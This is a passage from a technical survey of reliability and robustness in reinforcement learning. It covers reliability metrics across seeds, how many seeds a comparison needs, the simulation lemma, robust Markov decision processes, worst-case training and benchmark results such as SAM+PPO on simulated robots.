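An algorithm that scores in the thousands will usually vary by more points than one that scores in the tens. Chan and colleagues therefore divide the training metrics by the range of performance, which runs from the starting score to the 95th percentile. Suppose one algorithm improves from 0 to 100 and has an IQR of 10 across runs, while another improves from 0 to 20 and has an IQR of 4. The second varies less in points, but its normalised IQR is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the first.

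This correction makes it harder for an algorithm to look reliable merely because it learns little. It can also overcorrect, because an algorithm that barely improves has a range close to zero, and dividing by that range may produce a very large number. For policies that have finished training, Chan and colleagues divide by the median return, which causes a similar problem when the median is near zero.

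To combine several tasks, Chan and colleagues rank the algorithms on each task and average the ranks. This prevents a task with large scores from dominating, but it hides the size of the differences. An algorithm that is steadier than the others on every task ranks first whether the margin is small or large.

A difference in average rank between two algorithms may be due to chance. To test this, Chan and colleagues pool the runs of both algorithms, divide them at random into two new groups and recalculate the difference, repeating the process many times. If the real difference is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it. They also correct for the number of comparisons, because a researcher who compares enough pairs of algorithms will eventually find a difference by chance.

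### The best performer is not always the most reliable

In their first experiment, Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC) on simulated robots that learn to walk, swim or reach for a target. They trained each algorithm 30 times on each task, for two million steps per run, and tested each final policy with 30 rollouts. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every training metric. Comparing only medians would have missed a good reason to choose SAC.

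SAC and TD3 both did relatively poorly on the two metrics for rollouts of a finished policy, so SAC's advantage in training didn't carry over to the policies a user would run. These poor results may reflect a trade-off between average return and consistency across rollouts, discussed later.

For their second experiment, Chan and colleagues used existing training data for four variants of DQN on 60 Atari games. One variant, Rainbow, had significantly better median performance than another, IQN, but IQN was at least numerically better on many of the reliability metrics.

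The two experiments provide different amounts of evidence about rare failures. The Atari data contain only five runs of each algorithm per game. If one run in ten fails, five runs will include no failures 59% of the time, and 30 runs only 4% of the time. The average ranks over 60 games are more trustworthy than those for any one game because they draw on 300 runs per algorithm. For the robot tasks, Chan and colleagues tuned selected hyperparameters for final performance, so the rankings might change if a user tuned for reliability.

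Neither experiment measures robustness, because even the 60 games are separate tasks, each with its own policies. Algorithm A would score as highly reliable on these metrics even though its policies do badly on other poles.

The rankings also changed somewhat from task to task. On most of the robot tasks, SAC varied less across runs than the other algorithms, or about as little, but on HalfCheetah it varied slightly more. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring reliability on the task the user cares about.

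### The metrics in cyber defence

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) shows both the usefulness of these metrics and some ways to misread them. The researchers trained agents to protect simulated computer networks from a scripted attacker. They wanted to know whether the usual dense rewards, which deduct points at every step for each compromised machine, work better than sparse rewards, which are zero most of the time. One sparse reward gives a point whenever the network is clean, another deducts a point only in the worst situation, and a third does both.

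Since a policy's return depends on the reward used, Bates and colleagues scored every policy by the average number of compromised machines, where lower is better. They trained 25 policies for each version of the experiment and tested each one for 1,000 episodes. In MiniCAGE, a simulated company network with 13 machines, PPO gave these results (lower is better in every column):

| Reward | Compromised machines | Worst 5% of attempts | Dispersion across time (× 1,000) | Dispersion across runs |
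|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Sparse, positive and negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Dense (the default) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Sparse, negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The negative sparse reward had the steadiest training but the worst policies. As a policy improves, the worst situation becomes rarer and the agent has less to learn from, so training may settle at a poor level. The two rewards with the best average scores had more dispersion across runs than the default, and their worst attempts were worse. Bates and colleagues conclude that suitable sparse rewards produce policies with lower risk, which is true in their simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, but not in MiniCAGE. In Yawning Titan, the worst 5% averaged 2.16 and 2.87 compromised machines for the two positive sparse rewards and about 6.5 for the dense ones.

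In Yawning Titan, dispersion across time was 0.08 to 0.11 for the sparse rewards and 2.33 to 2.45 for the dense ones, in the same units as the table. Bates and colleagues take the lower values as a sign that sparse rewards are more reliable across training runs, but the metric measures variation within a run. On their metric for variation across runs, one dense reward tied with the best sparse one at 0.12. The gap within runs may also be partly due to the scale of the rewards, because a dense reward can fall by 50 points in one step when the network has 50 machines, and the formula given for this metric does not correct for scale.

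For the metric across runs, Bates and colleagues correct each run's average reward by subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation σ, then take the IQR. If μ and σ come from the same 25 runs, as the formula suggests, the result no longer measures how widely the runs differ, because dividing by σ gives every set of runs the same standard deviation. For algorithm C the figure would be 3 / 34.7, or about 0.09. If C's failed run had scored 90 instead of 20, the uncorrected IQR would still be 3 but the standard deviation would fall to 3.8, so the figure would rise to about 0.79, which is a worse score even though the algorithm would be more reliable.

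Counting the runs that reached the best possible score is simpler and gives better evidence. In the 50-machine version of Yawning Titan, with the attacker moving first, the best possible average is 0.90 compromised machines. All 25 runs with each of the two positive sparse rewards reached it, and none of the runs with a dense reward did. The positive sparse rewards were clearly more reliable, as well as more effective, than the dense rewards on this task.

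Bates and colleagues also retrained the agents with a random order of moves, and the average for the positive-and-negative reward in the 50-machine network rose from 0.90 to 18.04. This rise concerns the algorithm's robustness, which the reliability metrics do not measure. Some of it may be unavoidable, since the random order makes the task harder and the best possible score is unknown.

### Repeating a run exactly

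Running the same program twice with the same seed seems the most direct test of reliability. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) did this in *GzDRL* with Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. Gazebo usually exchanges messages with the learning program through separate software, and the delays vary. An action may therefore take effect on time in one run and a few simulation steps late in another, which is enough to make the runs diverge. Haridevan and colleagues put the simulator and the learner in a single process, so that each action takes effect at the next step.

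They then trained a simulated drone to hover, using PPO. Five runs with the same seed all ended with a return of 18.43, and the saved networks were identical at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, and no checkpoints matched. The environment's own seed stayed fixed throughout, so a user might see more variation than this.

The identical runs show that the software is deterministic. They say nothing about the reliability of PPO, because any algorithm would have a spread of zero under these conditions. Even algorithm B would score 50 every time if someone kept repeating its second seed. Exact repetition is still valuable for finding errors, since a programmer who changes one line and gets a different result knows that the line caused it. Reliability across training runs is a statistical property, and measuring it requires different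 seeds. (Whether different seeds also produce similar policies is a separate question.)

Runs often can't be repeated exactly. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with an extra reward from a model that compares camera images with written descriptions. In the hardest traffic, the share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, with ten seeds per method. A second set of runs, intended for another purpose, turned out to have the same effective configuration. On the four seeds common to both sets, the share of high-cost episodes differed by 11.5 percentage points, almost as much as the apparent benefit of the method.

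The second set, with five seeds, had an overall rate of 27.6%. If Tetteh and Fleming had reported only that set, the improvement would have been 4 points instead of 12.2. They treat the direction of the effect as detectable but its size as imprecise, which seems fair, since their 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 3.2 points to one of 21.8. On a simulated racetrack, returns in identically configured reruns differed by up to 47% at some points in training. Tetteh and Fleming advise others to try to reproduce the average over seeds, with its interval, rather than any single training run.

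### How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds depends on how much results vary and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies a standard formula to language models, which developers often train further with reinforcement learning after they have learned from text:

n ≈ 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

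Here n is the number of seeds for each of the two methods, σ is the standard deviation across seeds, and Δ is the true difference between the methods. The usual values, z_α = 1.96 and z_β = 0.84, give a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size Δ.

Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. At that level, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. Papers often report 2-point gains from one to three seeds, and many of those gains would be indistinguishable from luck if the standard deviation were always this large.

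The formula also shows why Tetteh and Fleming's estimate was so imprecise. Their standard deviations across seeds were 12.2 and 8.9 points for the two methods. If we replace 2σ² with the sum of the two variances, detecting a 12.2-point difference would take about 12 seeds per method, slightly more than the ten they had.

Researchers can also reduce σ. In one of Verma's comparisons, a model with its weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7. The σ in the formula must measure variation between separate training runs, not variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a short test. With 36 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin from the test alone is about 16 points either way.

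Verma's figure of 5 points comes from one practitioner's runs on one or a few graphics processors, and other recent figures are much lower. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods on models of two sizes, with three seeds each. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks had standard deviations between 0.40 and 0.60 points. With those values, the formula requires at most two seeds to detect a 2-point gain.

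Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If scores follow a bell curve, an estimate of 0.60 from three runs is compatible with a true value of almost 4, which would raise the number of seeds required from 2 to about 56. But all four estimates agree, which makes so high a value unlikely. *WinDOM* (2026) also found little variation in a different task, locating items on a computer screen, where three runs that differed only in their seed ended within 0.9 points of each other on all three tests.

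These runs had less room to diverge than runs that train a cart-pole agent from scratch. In *WinDOM*, every run began with the same already capable network. The seed determined which 8,000 training examples the run used, their order, and the random sampling of the model's answers. Averaging over several benchmarks also reduces the variation. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which covers a related way for a model to learn from its own answers, reports standard deviations of up to 1.2 points on single benchmarks but only 0.3 to 0.4 on the average.

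*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives some support to Verma's higher figure. It estimates that fine-tuning experiments on a 35-billion-parameter model would need about 11 seeds per method to detect a 6.3-point effect and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect. If the calculation used the same formula, the standard deviation was slightly over 5 points. This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning also includes training on worked examples. Noisy experiments may therefore need 99 seeds, but that count is a poor general rule, and researchers need to measure σ for their own model and test.

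Whether an improvement holds across seeds can also depend on the score used. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, with a modified version on problems from a mathematics competition. When the model had 256 attempts at each problem, the modified version scored 2.3 to 4.4 points higher than GRPO across all three seeds. With one attempt, it scored 1.0 point higher with seed 42 but 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with the other two. Seed 42 was the main experiment, so a reader who saw only that run would have thought the modified version was better with one attempt too.

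## Robustness as performance across a set of similar environments

The metrics of Chan and colleagues apply to a fixed environment. A robustness test changes the environment, so the tester has to decide how different two environments can be and still count as similar. The tester can measure the difference with a physical quantity, such as the length of a pole, or by comparing the environments' transition probabilities and rewards. The second method makes it possible to prove a limit on how much a policy's return can change.

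### How much a small change can cost

The usual mathematical model of an environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The value of a policy at a state, written V(s), is the policy's expected discounted return from that state.

Suppose two environments have the same states and actions. Let ε_r be the largest difference between their rewards for any state and action, and let ε_P be the largest L1 distance between their transition probabilities. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states. If a robot's chance of falling at a step rises from 0.100 to 0.105, its chance of staying upright drops by the same 0.005, so the distance is 0.01. The largest possible distance is 2, when the two environments never lead to the same next state.

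If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much the value of a fixed policy can differ between the two environments:

|V(s) − V′(s)| ≤ ε_r / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_P · R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

The derivation is short. A state's value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, so the two values can differ for three reasons:

- The immediate rewards differ, by at most ε_r.
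- The next states have different probabilities. The L1 distance counts each bit of shifted probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so at most ε_P/2 of the probability shifts. Values lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note for R_max = 1. After discounting, the shift can therefore cost at most γ · ε_P · R_max / (2(1 − γ)).
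- The next states may themselves have different values in the two environments. If D is the largest such difference anywhere, this adds at most γD.

Together these give D ≤ ε_r + γ · ε_P · R_max / (2(1 − γ)) + γD. Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

The bound grows quickly with the discount factor γ. With R_max = 1, equal rewards and ε_P = 0.01, it rises from 0.45 when γ = 0.9 to 49.5 when γ = 0.99, while the highest possible value rises from 10 to 100. Chi and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. It enters the bound twice because a longer horizon gives a failure more chances to happen and leaves more reward to lose when it does.

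The actual loss can be nearly as large as the bound. Suppose one machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks, while another has a 0.5% chance of breaking for good at each step. The L1 distance between their transition probabilities is 0.01. With γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of ten steps, the value falls from 10 to 9.57, which is close to the maximum drop of 0.45 that the bound allows. With γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of a hundred steps, it falls from 100 to 66.9, a loss of about a third.

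The lemma also limits how much retraining can help. If every policy's value changes by at most B, the old best policy is at most 2B worse in the altered environment than the new best policy, because the old one may lose up to B and the new one may gain up to B. In the γ = 0.9 case, retraining from scratch could improve the value by at most 0.9 points out of 10.

### Similar environments that the lemma treats as different

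Many changes that look tiny are as large as possible by this measure. In a deterministic game, each action leads to exactly one next state. If a change to the game moves the ball one pixel further left, the probability of the old next state drops from 1 to 0 and that of the new one rises from 0 to 1. The L1 distance is 2, the same as if the ball had jumped to the other side of the screen. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound is 90, which is useless because all values lie between 0 and 10.

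The same is true of pole length in cart-pole, because the pole moves deterministically. A pole one millimetre longer ends up in a slightly different position, which counts as an entirely different state. Yet the policies that Ghosh and colleagues trained on the normal pole scored almost as well on poles half or twice as long. A policy can therefore be robust to the difference between two environments that are as far apart as the lemma allows.

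In such cases, it is better to measure how far the next state moves. If it moves by at most d, and the policy's value changes by at most L per unit of distance, the argument above gives a bound of γLd / (1 − γ) when rewards are equal. The bound is informative as long as nearby states have similar values. But L may be very large if a one-pixel difference determines whether the ball hits the paddle, or if the policy reacts differently to nearly identical images, as can happen in altered Atari games.

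### An optimal controller with almost no margin for error

Control engineers encountered the problem of small changes with large effects long before deep reinforcement learning. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) revisits a well-known example by the control theorist John Doyle. A controller has to steady an unstable system with two state variables using a noisy measurement of only one of them. The objective penalizes squared errors and squared control effort. Engineers can calculate the optimal controller for this kind of problem exactly. It estimates the full state from past measurements and acts on the estimate.

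In Doyle's example, the optimal controller works only if the system responds to its commands with between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the expected strength. A motor that was 0.1% too strong would make the system unstable. The simulation lemma gives no useful bound here, because squared errors can grow without limit, which makes R_max infinite.

Venkataraman and Seiler then treated the same task as a reinforcement learning problem. They started from 30,000 random policies, improved each one by 100 gradient steps and kept the best. Its objective value was about 8% worse than the optimum, and it kept the system stable for responses between 0.9633 and 1.0109 times the expected strength. This range is wider than the optimal controller's, but a motor 2% too strong would still make the system unstable.

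The optimal controller is itself fragile. Noisy training data cannot explain this fragility, because Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the rewards and gradients exactly instead of estimating them from rollouts. A perfectly reliable algorithm that found the optimal controller in every training run would therefore produce a fragile controller every time.

The controller lacks robustness partly because it doesn't see the full state. For the same kind of system and cost function, an optimal controller that does has provably good margins. Venkataraman and Seiler propose randomly disturbing the commands during training. Larger disturbances make the controller more robust but worsen its performance on the undisturbed system, so the engineer must choose a compromise. The method improved the margins on Doyle's example and on a simplified model of a flexible body.

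### Planning for the worst environment in a set

Problems like Doyle's led control theorists to design for the worst case. In H-infinity control, the designer treats errors in the model as disturbances and looks for the controller that suffers least from the worst of them. As Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain, this amounts to a game with the following score:

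‖z‖² − c²‖w‖²

Here z is the system's error, w is the disturbance and c is a constant. The controller tries to minimize the score, while an imaginary opponent chooses w to maximize it. The second term penalizes the opponent for large disturbances. In 2005, Morimoto and Doya brought this kind of game into reinforcement learning.

The same year, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for planning with uncertain transition probabilities. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, credit them with the robust Markov decision process. It replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set 𝒫, and the aim is to find the policy π with the highest worst-case return:

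max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π when the transition probabilities are P. To find such a policy, one solves the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ]

The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a state to the reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust version adds a minimum, so that the average is taken under the least favourable transition probabilities for the action.

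A computer can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V, calculating the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the initial error is left after 50 rounds. This works for the robust version because, if two guesses differ by at most D at every state, their averages under any given probabilities also differ by at most D, and so do the lowest of those averages. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) proves the same property for a version with an extra term that encourages exploration.

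The equation uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This is correct only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for another. Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. Suppose a drone flies to a customer and back, and each leg succeeds with probability 0.9 in a tailwind and 0.6 in a headwind. If the wind keeps the same direction all day, one leg has a tailwind and the other a headwind, so the round trip succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for either wind direction. A rectangular set would also allow a headwind both ways, which would lower the worst case to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

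In cart-pole, a rectangular set would likewise allow the pole to be long whenever it leans left and short whenever it leans right, although a real pole has one length. Rectangularity makes the calculation manageable, but the result may be too pessimistic. Zouitine and colleagues therefore use non-rectangular sets in their benchmark of six simulated robot tasks, where the tester varies up to three physical quantities, such as a robot's torso mass.

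### A fast action and a slow action

Planning for the worst case can change a decision, as in the following example. A machine repeats one of two actions until it fails, which ends the task. The fast action earns 10 per step and normally fails with probability 0.10, but this probability could be as high as 0.20. The slow action earns 6 per step and normally fails with probability 0.02, which could be as high as 0.03. The machine still earns the reward on the step when it fails, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

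If f is the probability of failure and r the reward, repeating an action has the value V = r + 0.9(1 − f)V. Solving for V gives r / (1 − 0.9(1 − f)).

| | Reward per step | Nominal failure probability | Nominal value | Worst failure probability | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast action | 10 | 0.10 | 52.6 | 0.20 | 35.7 |
| Slow action | 6 | 0.02 | 50.8 | 0.03 | 47.2 |

An ordinary planner chooses the fast action, and a robust planner chooses the slow one. The slow action earns 1.8 fewer points under normal conditions but 11.5 more in the worst case. Even choosing the fast action once lowers the worst-case total, from 47.2 to 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 47.2, or 44.0.

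The simulation lemma is much less precise here than a direct calculation. The fast action's L1 distance is 0.2, so the lemma bounds the loss at 90 points, whereas the actual loss is 16.9.

The robust choice depends heavily on the uncertainty set. If the fast action's failure probability could rise to at most 0.12, its worst-case value would be 48.1, and the robust planner would choose the fast action too.

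### Steady scores and high worst-case scores

The slow action loses less than the fast one when conditions worsen, and it also has the better worst case. These two advantages do not always go together. Suppose three policies have the following average returns in a nominal environment and an altered one:

| | Nominal | Altered | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100 | 60 | **80** | 60 | 40 |
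| Policy 2 | 70 | 65 | 67.5 | **65** | 5 |
| Policy 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **0** |

Policy 1 has the best average performance, policy 2 has the best worst-case performance, and policy 3's performance changes least across the environments. Zouitine and colleagues define robust reinforcement learning as the search for the best worst-case performance, so policy 2 is the most robust by their definition. If robustness means that performance changes little, policy 3 is the most robust, although it would be a poor choice.

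The two meanings of robustness, a high worst-case score and consistent scores across environments, imply each other when scores are high. In cart-pole, where the maximum score is 500, a policy whose worst average is 490 cannot vary by more than 10 points between environments. Conversely, consistency ensures a good worst case only if the policy scores well in at least one environment. For example, a policy that scores 95 in the nominal environment and never loses more than 2 points must score at least 93 everywhere in the set.

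A tester can also compare each policy with the best possible one for each environment. If the best possible scores were 100 in the nominal environment and 65 in the altered one, policy 1 would fall short by 0 and 5 points, and policy 2 by 30 and 0. Policy 1 now looks better, because most of its 40-point drop was unavoidable. This measure requires knowing the best possible score in every environment.

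### Is worst-case training too cautious?

A common complaint is that policies trained for the worst case give up too much performance in ordinary conditions. Moos and colleagues explain that a worst-case method ignores how likely each environment is. Mankowitz and colleagues recommend training robust agents but write that they can be overly conservative.

With these two actions, the complaint is justified when wet days are rare. Suppose failures are at their worst on wet days and at their normal level on dry days. The fast action then has the higher average as long as fewer than about 13% of days are wet. If only 1% of days are wet, a robust planner gives up 1.8 points on 99 days out of 100 to save 11.5 on the other. That is worthwhile only if a bad day does harm that the rewards leave out.

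This calculation assumes that the planner knows how often it rains. If the planner knows only a range, distributionally robust optimization offers a compromise. It looks for the policy with the best average under the least favourable probabilities that the planner considers possible. If between 5% and 10% of days are wet, the least favourable figure is 10%, where the fast action still wins by 50.9 to 50.5. If the figure could be as high as 20%, the slow action wins by 50.1 to 49.2. (Aversion to bad luck within a single environment can be mathematically equivalent to robustness of this kind, as discussed later.)

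Mankowitz and colleagues propose another compromise, called soft-robust, which uses the average transition probabilities over the uncertainty set instead of the worst ones. This can favor a different action than averaging performance over whole days. If 10% of days are wet, the fast action's average failure probability is 0.11, which gives a value of 50.3, while the slow action's is 0.021, which gives 50.5. The soft-robust planner would therefore choose the slow action, although the fast one has the better average over whole days. Averaging the probabilities amounts to assuming that the weather changes at random from step to step, so the method is better suited to conditions that do vary that way.

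Domain randomization is a simpler method in which the trainer runs the agent in many variants of the environment and maximises its average return over all of them. Zouitine and colleagues point out that this does not optimise the worst case but has worked convincingly in applications.

Excessive caution may also come from the uncertainty set. In one humanoid task from Zouitine and colleagues' benchmark, torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 16.0. A policy trained to handle every mass in that range may give up much of the performance that a policy for a narrower range could keep. A rectangular set makes the policy still more cautious because it includes situations that cannot occur, such as the drone facing a headwind in both directions.

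In some applications, users want caution. Zouitine and colleagues give the example of an aircraft controller that must handle various configurations and atmospheric conditions without retraining. Good average performance would matter little if the controller failed in one of them.

### The tests by Mankowitz and colleagues

Experiments can test whether worst-case training substantially lowers performance in normal conditions and whether it helps outside the uncertainty set. In 2019, Mankowitz and colleagues tested their method on nine simulated control tasks by adding it to MPO, an algorithm that learns a value function and uses it to improve the policy.

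For each task, Mankowitz and colleagues chose three versions of the environment as the uncertainty set, such as three pole lengths. The agent acted only in the nominal version. Whenever the algorithm updated its estimate of an action's value, it also simulated that step in all three versions. The robust method then used the lowest of the three results, and the soft-robust method used their average. The researchers trained every method five times and tested the policies on three other versions not used in training. In the balancing task, these versions had poles of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres.

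The robust policies did better than the ordinary ones on the unseen versions of all nine tasks. The soft-robust policies beat the ordinary ones on eight tasks but did not beat the robust ones. On the two tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues studied more closely, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, the robust policies were also competitive in the nominal environment, which suggests that robustness reduced their performance there only slightly.

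The robust method has access to more simulated experience, so Mankowitz and colleagues checked whether that explained its success. They gave the ordinary agent three times as many episodes. Its performance on the unseen versions did not improve and sometimes fell, because it became even more specialised to the nominal environment. They also trained an agent by domain randomization on the same three versions, and it did clearly worse than both of their methods.

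They attribute the advantage over domain randomization to preparing for an adversary. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the soft-robust method uses an average, as domain randomization does, and also beat it. Domain randomization also normally relies on wide variety, and three versions are very few. The result is fair evidence that a small uncertainty set is more useful inside the value update than as a list of training environments, but weak evidence against domain randomization in general.

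The tests also favoured the robust method in one respect, because the nominal environment was always the mildest version in the uncertainty set and the unseen versions went further in the same direction. When Mankowitz and colleagues moved the nominal environment closer to the test versions, the ordinary agent improved, but the robust agent still did at least as well.

The choice of uncertainty set also affected performance. For the pendulum, the original set contained arms of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, while the test arms were 1.5 to 1.7 metres long. Moving the third training length closer to the test lengths improved the robust policy. In this experiment, robust training helped most when the designers had roughly anticipated the change in arm length.

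### Testing other kinds of change

Mankowitz and colleagues altered only the physics. Other researchers disturb what the agent observes or the actions it takes. Some train an opponent alongside the agent, as in robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), where the opponent pushes a simulated one-legged robot's foot while the agent tries to hop. Zouitine and colleagues warn that training the two together can settle at a point that isn't a solution of the game between them, which leaves the agent unprepared for the worst disturbances.

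*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of more than 60 tasks for comparing such methods. The tester can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment, at random or through an adversary, and can also change the robot's body or its surroundings. The adversary can be a language model that receives a description of the task and returns false readings. PPO's return on a four-legged robot fell more with this kind of adversary than with random noise.

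Gu and colleagues use two kinds of test. The first introduces a disturbance only after training, to test the robustness of a policy. The second introduces it during both training and testing, to test the algorithm. They added random noise to the observations or actions of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and found that PPO and SAC performed worse as the noise grew. Performance fell faster when the agents had trained without noise.

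Researchers have also tested algorithms designed to cope with changes. One, OMPO, did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant. On two robot-arm tasks, a method called RSC had steadier rewards during training than two other methods. RSC was designed to handle misleading relationships between features of a scene, such as an object's colour and position, and these tasks changed such features together. Its success there does not show that it would cope with other kinds of change, such as a heavier arm.

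One safety-oriented algorithm performed better with disturbances than without them, which suggests that some noise during training can help. In other tests, the disturbance may have made the task harder for any policy, so one cannot tell from the lower scores alone how much a better algorithm could improve them.

### Flat reward landscapes

In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) train for robustness without an uncertainty set. They look for policies whose return hardly changes when the neural network's parameters change slightly. If the return is plotted against the parameters, the graph is nearly flat around such a policy, whereas a fragile policy sits on a narrow peak. The idea is that small changes to the parameters produce small changes in the policy's actions, so a policy in a flat region should also tolerate disturbed actions.

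SAM+PPO looks for a plateau by combining PPO with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each update, the algorithm first moves the network's parameters a short distance in the direction that worsens the return most. It then calculates how to improve the policy from there and applies that change to the original parameters. In a simple navigation task, ordinary PPO took the shortest path through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while SAM+PPO kept a safer distance from them.

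The mathematical argument is weaker than the title of the paper suggests. Lee and Yoon's main proposition relates the size of the plateau, E, to the size of the disturbance in its actions, Δ, that a policy can tolerate:

Δ ≤ ‖J‖ · E + O(E²)

J measures how strongly the network's average action responds to changes in its parameters, and the last term is small if E is small. The inequality does not guarantee robustness, because it gives an upper limit on the tolerable disturbance and a guarantee would need a lower one. Lee and Yoon also describe the link to changed transition probabilities as informal, so the evidence for robustness to a changed environment comes mainly from their experiments.

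They trained four algorithms on three simulated robots, with five seeds each, and then changed the robots' weight and the friction of the ground. The other algorithms were ordinary PPO, RARL and RNAC, which trains for uncertain transition probabilities. Each cell below gives the average return before and after the change.

| Robot and change | PPO | RNAC | RARL | SAM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, torso 20% heavier | 4,837 → 3,865 | 5,485 → 4,844 | 6,561 → 6,016 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
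| Hopper (one leg), torso 20% heavier | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,303 → 1,759 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
| Walker2d (two legs), torso 20% heavier | 4,957 → 782 | 4,373 → 741 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 12% lower | 4,723 → 4,774 | 5,446 → 5,422 | 6,560 → 6,516 | 6,562 → 6,539 |
| Hopper, friction 12% lower | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,653 → 679 | 3,136 → 2,161 | 3,500 → 2,728 |
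| Walker2d, friction 12% lower | 4,996 → 4,756 | 4,438 → 3,844 | 4,426 → 2,828 | 5,073 → 5,134 |

SAM+PPO had the highest return after every change to the environment. When the Walker2d torso became heavier, PPO lost 84% of its return, while SAM+PPO lost none. RNAC, although labelled a robust algorithm, had the best score on Hopper with normal friction but by far the worst with lower friction.

The fourth row shows why the size of the drop isn't enough. When friction fell on HalfCheetah, PPO lost nothing and SAM+PPO lost 23 points. PPO was slightly more consistent, but SAM+PPO still scored about 1,800 points more.

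Poor reliability makes some of these comparisons uncertain. In the unchanged HalfCheetah environment, RARL averaged 6,561 in the experiment on mass but 4,996 in a related experiment on disturbed actions. This 1,565-point gap is almost three times the loss from a heavier torso. The tables don't report the spread across seeds, so small gains such as SAM+PPO's 9 points on Hopper can't be distinguished from chance. The largest differences, such as those on Walker2d, are much harder to attribute to chance.

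Lee and Yoon also added noise to the rewards during training and then tested the policies in the normal environment. In the notation J(s, d, e), this changes the training environment d but not the test environment e. PPO's return on Walker2d fell from 4,780 to 2,204, and SAM+PPO's from 5,120 to 4,226. This kind of robustness matters to users whose reward measurements are unreliable. Testing a finished policy doesn't isolate it, and neither does retraining and testing in the same altered environment.

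### A wider comparison of robust algorithms

Researchers usually test a new method on the kind of change they designed it for. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, put 17 existing robust algorithms, including RARL and domain randomization, into one library and evaluated them under 273 combinations of disturbances. The disturbances included delays, changes in a scene's appearance, and changes to observations, actions and physics.

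On average, the robust algorithms did better than standard ones, so the advantage that Mankowitz and colleagues found in 2019 extends beyond the tasks they tested. But both kinds of algorithm performed much worse as the changes grew. The gains varied between tasks and kinds of change, and were larger for algorithms that learn by interacting with an environment than for those that learn from a fixed dataset.

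Chen and colleagues also found that the kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict which changes it would handle well. An engineer who expects a robot to become heavier therefore still has to test policies on heavier robots, even if they were trained with an algorithm designed for altered physics. The tests need enough training seeds to show whether the algorithm is robust or did well by chance.

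## Small changes to Atari games and what they did to trained agents

Atari video games have been a standard test of reinforcement learning for over a decade, and the best agents now outscore expert players. In the usual test, an agent plays exactly the game it trained on. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered the games after training and tested the agents without further training. In the notation J(s, d, e), they changed the test environment e but not the training environment d, which tests the robustness of policies. They designed most of the alterations to make the games easier, because a lower score on an easier game is hard to attribute to added difficulty.

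### Altering a game through its memory

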